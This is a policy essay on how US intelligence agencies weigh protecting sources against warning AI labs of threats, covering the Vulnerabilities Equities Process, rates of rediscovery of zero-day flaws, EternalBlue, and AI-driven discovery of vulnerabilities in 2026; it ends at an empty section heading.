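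ODNI's *ICD 190*, the directive governing urgent "critical information" reports to senior officials, covers malicious cyber activity that has significant consequences and harms US national interests. A serious attack on an AI lab could meet that description. Senior officials might therefore get an urgent alert about the attack even though the other directive didn't require anyone to tell the lab.

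A separate policy on cyber threats fills part of the gap. In Executive Order 13636 of 2013, Obama instructed officials to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific organisations and to get them to those organisations quickly. The FBI also regularly contacts hacked companies. These warnings are closer to what a lab needs, because they don't require anyone to be in physical danger. But Obama also told officials to protect sources and methods when writing the reports, so they must still weigh the benefit of a warning against the harm of exposing a source. Because the order is about cyber threats, it may not cover a bribed engineer either.

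### Dutch spies in Cozy Bear's network

One of the best-documented cases of an agency acting on very sensitive access began in the summer of 2014, when a hacker for the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, broke into the network of a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The building turned out to house Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group that had been attacking governments and companies since 2010. The Dutch could follow the group's work as it happened. They also hacked a security camera in the corridor, photographed everyone who entered the group's room and compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies. From this they concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

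Most of this comes from de Volkskrant, which investigated with the television programme Nieuwsuur and relied on anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to comment. US officials provided some confirmation. According to The Independent, they told The Washington Post that a Western agency, which they did not name, had alerted the NSA and had hacked the Russians' computers and office cameras.

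In November 2014 the Dutch saw the Russian group Cozy Bear attack the US State Department. The AIVD and its military counterpart told the NSA's liaison officer at the American embassy in The Hague, who alerted the US agencies. FBI and NSA teams then fought the intruders for 24 hours, cutting them off each time they connected. The Dutch had told the teams where to find the group's command servers, which sent instructions to its malware inside the department. The NSA opened a direct line to AIVD headquarters to get new information faster.

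The defenders eventually drove the Russians out of the State Department, but the Russians had already used their access to send a White House employee an email that seemed to come from the department. The employee entered a password on a fake website, and the hackers got into White House email, including some of Obama's correspondence. The Dutch detected that too and alerted the Americans.

The Russians might have realised from such a fast response that someone was watching them. Yet the AIVD was still inside their network in the summer of 2015, at least seven months after the State Department battle, when it saw the group attack the Democratic Party. Perhaps the Russians attributed the Americans' speed to good defence. This case shows that an agency can keep its source even after an obvious reaction, though one case can't show how often an agency will be so lucky.

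It is not clear how the access ended. De Volkskrant reported that it lasted between one and two and a half years, and explained its end only in general terms, saying that hacking groups often change their methods and that even a new firewall can lock an intruder out. American officials later told reporters that a "western ally" had helped, and in March 2017 the NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, publicly described being able to watch the attackers change their methods. Even on the longest estimate, the Dutch would have lost access by about the beginning of 2017, so Ledgett's remarks probably came too late to have caused the loss.

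The leaks damaged the partnership. Dutch officials were angry, some felt betrayed, and both Dutch services became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. The harm came from Americans talking about the source afterwards. De Volkskrant did not report any harm from the warning itself.

An AI lab under the same attack would have been harder to help. At the State Department, government teams were defending a government network, so the NSA could work with Dutch intelligence without explaining that work to an outsider. The NSA would probably have needed Dutch consent to give a lab the server addresses, and the lab would have needed either cleared staff or a version of the information that hid its source. Each of these steps takes time, and the State Department battle lasted only a day.

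### Do agencies protect too much?

Officials who resist disclosure argue that losing a source means losing many future warnings. If every warning carried a one-in-five chance of exposing the source, the agency could give five warnings, on average, before losing it. If the first goes to a lab facing a minor theft, a hospital or a power company may go without one later. Careless disclosure also affects people who had nothing to do with the original warning, as the Dutch reaction shows. When Trump said in 2026 that his appointee Pulte could declassify whatever he wanted, a former official said the risks included "blowing up cyber exploits", endangering relationships with foreign countries and getting people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*).

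The same reasoning also counts against hoarding sources. A source that an agency never uses for warnings protects no companies, although it may still inform the president or the military. The case for silence depends on future uses at least as valuable as warning a company now, and outsiders cannot check whether those uses ever come.

Critics argue that agencies classify and withhold too much because officers risk more by sharing information than by withholding it. An officer who exposes a source may be investigated and lose their career. If the officer keeps quiet and a lab's model weights are stolen, the harm falls on the lab and perhaps the whole country, and the lab may never learn that it could have been warned. The 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001, made a similar point about sharing between agencies. It found that officials risked punishment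 for sharing, got little reward for it, and faced no consequences for the long-term harm of over-classification.

In the earlier example, officials should warn the lab if its losses from the theft would exceed two-thirds of the source's remaining value. An official who gives those losses only half their true weight would warn the lab only if they exceeded four-thirds of that value. If the losses fell between these two thresholds, a warning would be worth the risk, but the lab wouldn't get one. The official could make this mistake without acting in bad faith, just by paying closer attention to the agency's own losses.

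The government has repeatedly acknowledged that it over-classifies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, the Obama White House presented the order partly as a remedy, and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. The Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to promote standard formats for classified and unclassified reports, and wider use of markings that show which parts of a document are classified. Both should make it easier to separate a usable warning from details about its source.

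Official findings on the scale of the problem are more mixed. In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a small sample of documents and found no sign of widespread misclassification, but officials in several parts of the department persistently misunderstood the classification rules. The review covered one department's documents in general, so it is weak evidence about how intelligence on threats to AI labs is classified.

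The argument about incentives holds even if officials apply the rules correctly. The intercept about the engineer would deserve its classification under any sensible reading of Obama's order, yet the lab could still miss a warning worth giving. An uncleared lab cannot use the procedure that lets holders of classified information challenge its status, because it holds none. These rules also give no vote to a department that might speak for the lab, such as Commerce, when the NSA decides whether to release what it knows.

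## How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it

The Commerce Department does have a vote when the secret is a software flaw. It sits with nine other departments and agencies on a board that decides whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret for use in spying, police work or military hacking. Officials call this the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. For example, the FBI might want to keep a flaw in a phone so that it can read a suspect's messages, while the Treasury might want it fixed because bankers use that phone.

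The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter the White House published on 15 November 2017, sets the rules. Disclosure is the default unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. However, the charter is only presidential policy, and no statute obliges agencies to disclose the flaws they find.

### How the process became public

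Officials wrote the first charter in 2010, but most agencies did not follow it for about three years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, described that period in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day. He said the NSA reviewed the flaws it found but did not pass the decisions up to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, and that the other agencies had little part in those decisions.

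The public learned of the process in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that many websites used. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had exploited it to collect intelligence. ODNI denied this. To support the denial, it revealed that the government had a formal review process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities", but it did not mention that agencies had ignored the process for its first three years.

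A lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016. A new charter came out in 2017, a few months after hackers used EternalBlue, a leaked tool widely attributed to the NSA, to cause billions of dollars of damage (Gaudion, 2024, *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*). The new charter puts the NSC in charge and gives priority to the public's security, whereas the 2010 charter emphasised the government's own interests.

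### From discovery to the review board

Suppose the CIA found the zero-day from the earlier example, in a make of firewall used by several foreign ministries and several American AI labs. The CIA must submit the flaw for review if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known. Anything found since February 2010, when the first charter took effect, counts as new. A flaw is publicly known if the maker is aware of it or if someone has published it. So if the maker knows about the flaw but hasn't fixed it, the CIA can keep using it without asking the board.

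The charter also leaves out weaknesses that are not errors in the product, such as poor configuration, misuse of ordinary features, and devices designed without security features. The last exclusion could matter to a lab's data centre, because many of the industrial controllers that run pumps, cooling and power accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network. An agency that knew how to shut down a data centre's cooling this way would not have to submit the weakness for review.

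The CIA sends its submission to the NSA, which serves as the executive secretariat. The submission describes the flaw, lists the affected products, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or "restricting" it, the charter's word for keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency that claims an equity has five business days to say whether it agrees with the CIA. If it disagrees, its experts must meet the CIA's experts and the secretariat within seven business days and try to agree. If they can't, they send options to the Equities Review Board.

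The board meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. Its members come from:

- the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence centre and the Secret Service
- the Energy Department
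- the Defense Department, including the NSA, Cyber Command and its cyber crime centre
- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

Other agencies can take part if they have a stake in a particular flaw. The members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. An agency that has a stake in the flaw and loses the vote can contest the result, which sends the dispute to the NSC.

The NSA's role is awkward because it circulates the submissions and keeps the records, but also finds and uses many flaws itself. It doesn't have the final say, though, and the charter made the White House's cybersecurity coordinator the director of the process. The NSA also has staff who defend the government's most sensitive networks, and the charter includes both them and the agency's spies in the Defense Department's delegation.

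### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter sorts the considerations into four groups, the longest of which covers defence. Members consider who uses the product and how many users it has, what access an attacker would need, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. They also consider whether the maker would fix the flaw, how soon users would install the fix, and whether some other measure would protect them. Finally, they judge whether enough people would install a patch to make up for what attackers would learn from it.

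The next group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The members consider how useful the flaw has been or could be, particularly against high-priority targets, whether the government has another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would reveal a source or method. An agency could therefore argue against disclosing a flaw for the same reasons it might give for not warning an AI lab.

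The commercial group has a single question, about the risk to the government's relations with industry if companies found out that it had known about the flaw. For example, if labs discovered that the CIA had known about a hole in their firewalls and not told them, they might lose trust in the government and stop sending it reports of break-ins. The damage that an attack would do to companies is considered under defence instead. The last group contains the same question about relations with other countries.

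Under the annex, members should use repeatable methods where they can and always consider how common the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. But the annex assigns no weight to any of the questions, so two members could answer them all the same way and still vote differently. In the firewall case, Commerce might stress that thousands of companies have the device on the open internet, and the CIA might reply that it has no other way into the foreign ministries.

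Even the factual questions are hard. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws. It may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or banking machines. She doubted the government could do better.

### Options between disclosure and secrecy

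The board can also choose something in between. It can:

- give certain organisations advice on protecting themselves without telling them about the flaw
- limit how the government uses the flaw
- tell US and allied government bodies about it at a classified level
- let the maker know by indirect means, which the charter does not explain

Protective advice is the most useful of these for an AI lab. Officials might urge labs to block outside access to the firewall's management page, which would stop the CIA's exploit if it worked through that page. The foreign ministries would leave their firewalls unchanged, so the CIA could keep using the flaw against them. A security baseline could include the same instruction for every lab.

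But the advice has to be general enough to hide the flaw. If officials told labs to block an obscure function on one firewall model, anyone who saw the advice would know where to look. Some flaws have no workaround, so the only safe advice would be to unplug the device.

Limiting the government's use of a flaw would protect labs less. If the CIA agreed to use the exploit only against a few targets, the exploit would be less likely to be discovered, but a foreign service that found the same flaw would not be bound by that limit. Classified sharing between governments would protect an agency's own firewalls but leave the labs' firewalls exposed.

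### After the decision

If the board chooses disclosure, the CIA is responsible for telling the firewall's maker, because it presumably knows the flaw best. It can ask another agency to do this, which might keep the maker from learning who found the flaw. The charter's target for telling the maker is seven business days, when possible. In a disputed case, notifying other agencies and holding talks could take 13 business days, and the next regular board meeting might be a month after that. The maker might therefore hear of the flaw about two months after the CIA submitted it, even without an appeal. The charter sets no fixed deadline for the CIA to submit the flaw, but requires it to do so as soon as practicable.

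The CIA must then check whether the maker is fixing the flaw. If the maker refuses or is too slow, the government can take other steps to reduce the risk, but the charter gives it no power to order a fix. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws that the White House launched in July 2026, doesn't give it that power either, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

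If the board keeps the flaw, it must reconsider the decision every year until the government discloses the flaw or someone else exposes or fixes it. Under an emergency procedure, an agency that learns that criminals or foreign spies are exploiting the flaw must notify the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The emergency procedure only helps if an agency notices the attack. Unlike most defenders, the CIA knows what an attack through its firewall flaw would look like, but it can only recognise one on a network it monitors. If a foreign service used the flaw to copy a lab's weights, the evidence would be in the lab's own logs, and the lab would not know what to search for.

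### Flaws that bypass the board

The board does not see every flaw. If the CIA bought the firewall flaw from a broker, it may have signed a non-disclosure agreement that prevents it from telling the maker. Agreements with foreign governments can have the same effect, and the charter makes an exception for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. Agencies must keep a list of the flaws they exempt, report them to the board's chair, and tell the other members how many there are. Commerce might learn that the CIA had exempted six flaws without learning that one of them was in a firewall on thousands of American networks.

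The exception for purchases is the hardest to defend. As Zero Day points out, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. So the flaws that bypass the board are likely to include some that other buyers already have, and under the charter's defensive questions, that is a reason to disclose them. The exception also gives an agency that wants to avoid a vote a reason to buy a flaw instead of looking for it.

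The argument for the exceptions is that brokers and allies would otherwise withhold the flaws they know about. The US government would then know less, and the software's maker would be no better off. This is fairly convincing for allies, who attach similar conditions to other intelligence they share. It is weaker for brokers, since a government with a large budget could refuse to buy flaws without the right to disclose them, or pay more for that right.

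Another exemption favours disclosure. Flaws found during security research or the response to an attack do not go through the process if the finders intend to disclose them quickly. If CISA staff found the firewall flaw while removing hackers from a hospital's network, they could call the maker that afternoon.

### What the numbers show

The NSA made its best-known claim about disclosure in 2015, when it said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest were flaws that makers had already fixed or that the NSA had kept for national security reasons. It did not publish the total, so the rest could have been about nine flaws out of 100 or about 180 out of 2,000. The NSA also didn't say how serious the flaws were or how long it had used them before disclosing them. An agency could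 truthfully report the same percentage after disclosing 91 minor flaws and keeping the nine that gave access to the most valuable targets.

In 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, used public evidence to estimate how many zero-days the government held. He concluded that it probably had dozens and was adding fewer than ten a year, while many experts had assumed it had hundreds or thousands. His figure is an outsider's estimate and is now ten years old.

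The first official count covers fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* puts the number of flaws disclosed to makers or the public at 39. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years. The number since patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

The appendix does not give the number of flaws the government kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from it. At a rate of 90 percent, which officials have claimed in the past, 29 new disclosures would mean about three new flaws kept. But there is no evidence that this rate still applied in 2023, and it would not account for flaws that bypassed the board. The count of 39 would also exclude quick disclosures that skip the process.

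The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative because they suggest that the government had been holding at least ten flaws from earlier years, and that the annual review sometimes leads to disclosure. If the government still held dozens of flaws, as Healey had estimated, ten was a substantial share to disclose in one year. It isn't clear why the board changed its mind. The flaws may have lost their value to the agencies, or someone else may have started using them.

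The count stems from a reporting law that Congress enacted in December 2019, now in the U.S. Code as *Reports on intelligence community participation in vulnerabilities equities process of Federal Government*. According to Zero Day, the Director of National Intelligence must give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws were submitted, excluded from review and disclosed. A public appendix should cover disclosures and patches, starting with 2018. When Zero Day's article appeared in early 2025, only the 2023 appendix was available, and Senator Ron Wyden had published it, not the Director's office.

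### Criticisms and the government's answers

When the 2010 charter became public, civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody outside them checked the results. The 2017 charter did not add an outside member, so a lab, a firewall maker or a consumer group depends on Commerce or Homeland Security to argue its case.

The membership list does not by itself show a bias towards secrecy. Defense, the CIA, Justice and the intelligence director's office all hack or depend on hacking. The other six members have mainly economic, diplomatic or defensive interests, and could outvote those four if each member had one vote. But the six may not claim a stake (an "equity") in a decision, or may lack the expertise to dispute what the CIA says about its own exploit. An aide to Wyden complained that the public doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous,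 or how often "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the 2017 charter, gave the main argument for keeping some flaws. He wanted to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports. He called weighing the risks and benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government".

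This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI labs. The intelligence services most likely to steal model weights are among those capable actors, and an agency may need a zero-day to see what they are planning. But the labs benefit only if someone then warns them. The rules protecting sources may prevent that, which could leave a lab with neither a patch for its firewall nor a warning.

Critics have also wanted the process to have a firmer legal basis. In May 2017, days after the first big EternalBlue attack, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act, which would have established the review board by law, so that a later president could not abolish it without Congress. It would also have made the Secretary of Homeland Security the chair and required regular reports to Congress. The bill didn't pass. Six months after it was introduced, the White House published the board's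 charter, which met some of the demand for openness but kept the process under the president's control. New America, a think tank that had long campaigned for reform, welcomed the publication in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

After efforts to write the process into law failed, Congress settled for requiring reports. Gaudion finds the reporting duties inadequate, and she criticises the exceptions, the enforcement, and differences in how agencies decide what to submit. She thinks an audit of the stockpile by the intelligence agencies' inspector general would be a better remedy than another attempt at legislation. An inspector with clearances could see which flaws the agencies had excepted and why, which neither Commerce nor the public can do. The findings might still be classified.

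Because no statute governs the process, a president can change how readily agencies disclose flaws. Healey told Zero Day that the 90 percent figure was one of the few ways the White House could "set the dial" between defence and offence. He could easily imagine the Trump administration, he said, making secrecy the default. The administration had promised to expand government hacking. It would have to tell the intelligence committees about a change to the process, but not the public.

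There was still no public sign of a new charter in early December 2026. The reporting law in the U.S. Code still defines the process by the document of 15 November 2017 "or any successor document", and Healey and Daniel (2026) called for changes to it in *After the Flood* in September 2026. The 2017 text is partly out of date, because the White House abolished Joyce's post in 2018 and Homeland Security's cyber defence centre has since become part of CISA. Neither change makes the charter invalid, since it allows for an equivalent successor to Joyce, but outsiders can't easily tell who directs the process now.

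### Britain and China

Britain published its own equities process in November 2018, and Australia published a set of principles in 2019. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, cited both as a reason to expect reform in Washington too.

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, runs the British process, which also starts from a presumption of disclosure. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first and passes the cases it can't settle to a board with members from other parts of government. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, chairs the committee that oversees the system. This resembles the PATCH Act's plan to put a defensive department in charge, except that the centre is part of GCHQ. Britain also exempts some flaws, including those an ally has already considered and those in products their makers no longer support. A senior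 judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, reviews how GCHQ runs the process, an outside check that the American charter lacks.

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to Mosk (2026) in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and may not share them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Mosk found no sign that China had changed its policy around April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected American firms early access to Mythos Preview.

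Two days is usually too short to write and distribute a patch, so the ministry will often know about a flaw while every customer is still exposed to it. That early knowledge could help the ministry warn Chinese companies, but it could also give Chinese hackers flaws to exploit. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that the flaws reach organisations working with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency.

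Flaws in Chinese firms' products are still published despite the 2021 rule. Mosk found that 94 percent of the 2,099 published in the year to September 2026 were also in the main US database. But the rule gives the Chinese state time. American agencies have to find or buy most of the flaws they use, and the charter then requires them to justify keeping many of those. Chinese officials learn of flaws from the companies that make the products, and the rule requires no justification from them.

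## How soon others find the same flaw, and what AI has changed

When the review board lets the CIA keep its firewall flaw secret, American labs go on using a firewall that the CIA knows how to break into. The board can defend that choice only while foreign spies and criminals are unlikely to find the flaw themselves or steal the CIA's exploit. The best data on how often different people find the same flaw date from 2017, before AI models could do much of the searching.

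### "Nobody but us"

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use "nobody but us", or NOBUS. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave The Washington Post the example of an encryption weakness that would take acres of supercomputers to exploit. If no rival has the computers, he argued, the NSA has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed and may exploit it to protect Americans.

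The argument is strongest when a rival would need something physical, such as the supercomputers or a tap on a particular undersea cable. It is weaker for the CIA's firewall flaw, because the CIA's only advantage is that its analysts looked in the right place and, as far as they know, nobody else has. A foreign service with a few good analysts could soon look there too.

The board's members can't see which flaws foreign services have already found, so they have to estimate the rate of rediscovery, meaning how often someone else independently finds a flaw the government already holds.

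### Two estimates from 2017

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND had unusually good data for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). A private group that finds flaws and writes exploits let them study more than 200 of its zero-days from 2002 to 2016. About 40 percent were still secret during the study. Earlier researchers had mostly used flaws that were already public. Ablon told Threatpost, in *Zero days have staying power*, that this was the first study based on neither such flaws nor "manufactured data".

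RAND studied how long software flaws stay secret and how often someone else finds them. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and turning one into a working exploit typically took only 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). But a quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. No feature of a flaw predicted how long it would stay secret, so a board could not have identified which ones were safe to keep.

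The researchers measured rediscovery by checking how much of the group's stock of flaws other people had found and published in successive one-year periods. The typical figure was about 5.7 percent a year.

The rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year is lower than the lifetimes would suggest. At that rate, about 8 percent of the flaws would have become public after a year and a half, but a quarter had. An average life of 6.9 years would mean losing around 14 percent a year. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. In conference slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon defined the rediscovery rate as the share of flaws that others independently find and disclose in a given period, whereas any kind of disclosure can end a flaw's life. An agency estimating how long an exploit will last should probably use the higher rate.

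Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used open-source software, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers and the Android phone system. When two people report the same flaw, developers usually mark one report as a duplicate, so the researchers could count rediscoveries. They concluded that people independently found 15 to 20 percent of the flaws at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the share reached about 20 percent within 90 days.

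The two teams measured different sets of flaws. The Harvard data covered only flaws that people had found and chosen to report, in products that thousands of people examine, often for a cash reward. Such flaws are probably easier to find than average. The RAND flaws came from a wider range of products, and the specialists who found them kept them private and had reason to prefer flaws that would last. RAND could also count a rediscovery only after someone published it, whereas the Harvard data could include duplicate reports that the public never heard of.

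The exploits an intelligence agency keeps are more like those RAND studied, so the lower figure is the more natural starting point for the CIA. But both figures could be too low, because neither team could count the cases that matter most to an AI lab, where a foreign service found a flaw and said nothing. Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented their work together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2017 security conference panel that included Healey and Moussouris.

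How long a flaw lasts also depends on the kind of product. In a separate report, RAND found that flaws in office IT infrastructure had an average life of 1,115 days, or about three years, longer than in most other kinds of software. Firewalls presumably belong in that group. Three years is much less than 6.9, but this report used a database of published flaws, which leaves out any that are still secret.

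### From a yearly rate to a decision

If other people find a share r of flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw is still exclusive after t years is (1 − r)^t. For the CIA's firewall flaw, that gives:

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent (RAND) | 94% | 84% | 75% | 11.8 years |
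| 15 percent (Harvard, low) | 85% | 61% | 44% | 4.3 years |
| 20 percent (Harvard, high) | 80% | 51% | 33% | 3.1 years |
| 60 percent (illustrative) | 40% | 6% | 1% | 9 months |

Nobody has measured a rate of 60 percent. It is there to show what would happen if AI tools made searching much easier.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the rate of discovery never changes. Easy flaws are probably found first, so a flaw that has lasted five years may be less likely to be found by others than the table implies. But a new search tool could expose many old flaws in the same month, and a yearly average would not show that.

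Even a low rate of rediscovery adds up across a whole stock of flaws. If an agency held 50, others would find about three of them in a year at RAND's rate, ten at the Harvard team's higher rate and 30 at the illustrative rate. At RAND's rate, the chance that all 50 stayed exclusive for a year would be about 5 percent.

The board also has to weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the risk that hostile hackers will get it too. Let V be the value of using the flaw for another year, L the harm that hostile hackers would do with it before American users could install a patch, and p the chance that such hackers get it during that year. Keeping the flaw makes sense only if V is greater than p × L. Disclosure also puts people who are slow to install the patch at risk, but a patch next year would do the same, so that risk largely cancels out.

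Suppose another year of access to the foreign ministries is worth $20 million to the United States, and a hostile service with the same flaw would do $200 million of damage. The break-even point is a 10 percent chance that a hostile service finds the flaw that year. At RAND's 5.7 percent, the expected damage is $11.4 million, so the board should keep the flaw secret. At 20 percent it is $40 million, and at 60 percent it is $120 million, so in both cases the board should disclose the flaw.

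The assumption behind these figures, that everyone who finds the flaw is hostile, is too pessimistic because many would report it to the maker. If only half were hostile, the break-even rate of rediscovery would double to 20 percent. But a report to the maker would still end the CIA's access, so frequent rediscovery also reduces what the CIA can expect to gain by waiting.

### EternalBlue and the risk of theft

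A rival that steals an exploit doesn't need the skill to find the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. Cisco, a network equipment maker, confirmed that one of the firewall exploits in the first batch used a flaw in its products that it hadn't known about. The files appeared to date from 2013, so the NSA had probably known about the flaw for at least three years.

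The most damaging of the stolen tools was EternalBlue, which attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya, which both governments attributed to Russia's military, spread partly the same way. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in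 damage.

Microsoft released a patch 59 days before WannaCry, and most victims had not installed it, so the NSA's defenders can point out that its warning worked as intended. But if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, far fewer machines would still have been vulnerable in 2017. Each year the agency had judged that the tool was worth keeping, or at least had not changed its mind, and those judgements depended on its ability to guard the tool.

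The table above also fits theft poorly, because it treats each flaw as a separate risk, while a thief who gets into an agency's store can take dozens of exploits at once. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files, so the government's published record gives no basis for estimating how often this will happen. A board would still have to add some figure for theft to p, and the same figure would apply to flaws that nobody else could ever have found.

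An agency can also reveal an exploit by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and built its versions from the traces. If so, each time the CIA uses its firewall exploit, the people defending the ministries have another chance to record and copy it.

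### What AI tools found in 2026

In the past, people looking for flaws covered only a small part of any large program because each search took days or weeks of skilled work. Two people could search the same browser for a year and rarely find the same flaw. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes AI as moving the search from sparse to dense sampling.

A simple model shows why this should raise the rate of rediscovery. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the CIA holds one, and everyone else finds five at random during the year. The chance that they find the CIA's flaw is 5 percent. If AI tools let them find 60, the chance is 60 percent. The real figure would be lower if the CIA's flaw were unusually hard to find, and higher if the CIA had found it with the same AI models that other people use, since similar models may tend to find the same flaws.

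So far, researchers have published evidence about how many flaws AI tools find, which bears only indirectly on the model. In the first large effort, Project Glasswing, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before hackers and hostile governments had similar tools. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), Mythos Preview helped to identify 271 flaws in the browser Firefox, against 22 in earlier tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Fourteen of the 22 were highly severe. The severity of the 271 is not public, so the increase in serious flaws could be much smaller than twelvefold.

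Microsoft's results were similar. ProPublica, in an article republished by Techdirt, reported that a manager told engineers at a meeting in May that Mythos had lived up to Anthropic's claims. In April alone it had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, which companies use to share documents. The manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them and that staff were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

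These counts come from companies that ran a new tool on their own code with many engineers on hand, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the effort. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

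Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number that Google's analysts classed as high-risk rose faster, from 131 to 350.

Google counted disclosures across the whole industry, so some of the increase could reflect more software, including bad code written by AI, or companies reporting minor bugs they would once have fixed quietly. A doubling in disclosures also doesn't mean the rate of rediscovery has doubled. If the tools mostly find new flaws in new programs, others may be no more likely than before to find the CIA's old flaw.

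OpenAI published the most detailed figures in November. Its researchers had built a system in which AI agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws, tested each one, wrote an exploit and drafted a patch. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the results of one run in mid-October. The agents identified 2,308 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours. They built working exploits for 948, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploit.

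An attacker needs some access to a computer before using an exploit of this type, so none of the 948 would get a spy through a lab's firewall. But someone who had already tricked an employee out of a password might use one to gain much more access. The agents also drafted patches, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that Linux's maintainers were moving quickly to apply fixes. Until they finished, OpenAI held far more unpatched exploits than the dozens Healey thought the US government had in 2016, and it had the same need to guard them.

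One detail of the OpenAI run comes closer to measuring rediscovery. According to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026), people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. If other researchers started those discussions, then others had also found at least a third of the flaws. That would be well above either estimate from 2017, but Linux is one of the most closely studied programs in the world, and OpenAI's own reports to the maintainers may have prompted some of the discussion.

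None of these figures shows how often other people find the flaws a government is keeping. Only someone with the list of those flaws could measure that. Each month, the intelligence agencies could compare new public disclosures with the flaws they hold and publish the percentage that matched, without naming any product. ODNI's public appendix for 2023 contains no such figure.

### A weakness that two labs found separately

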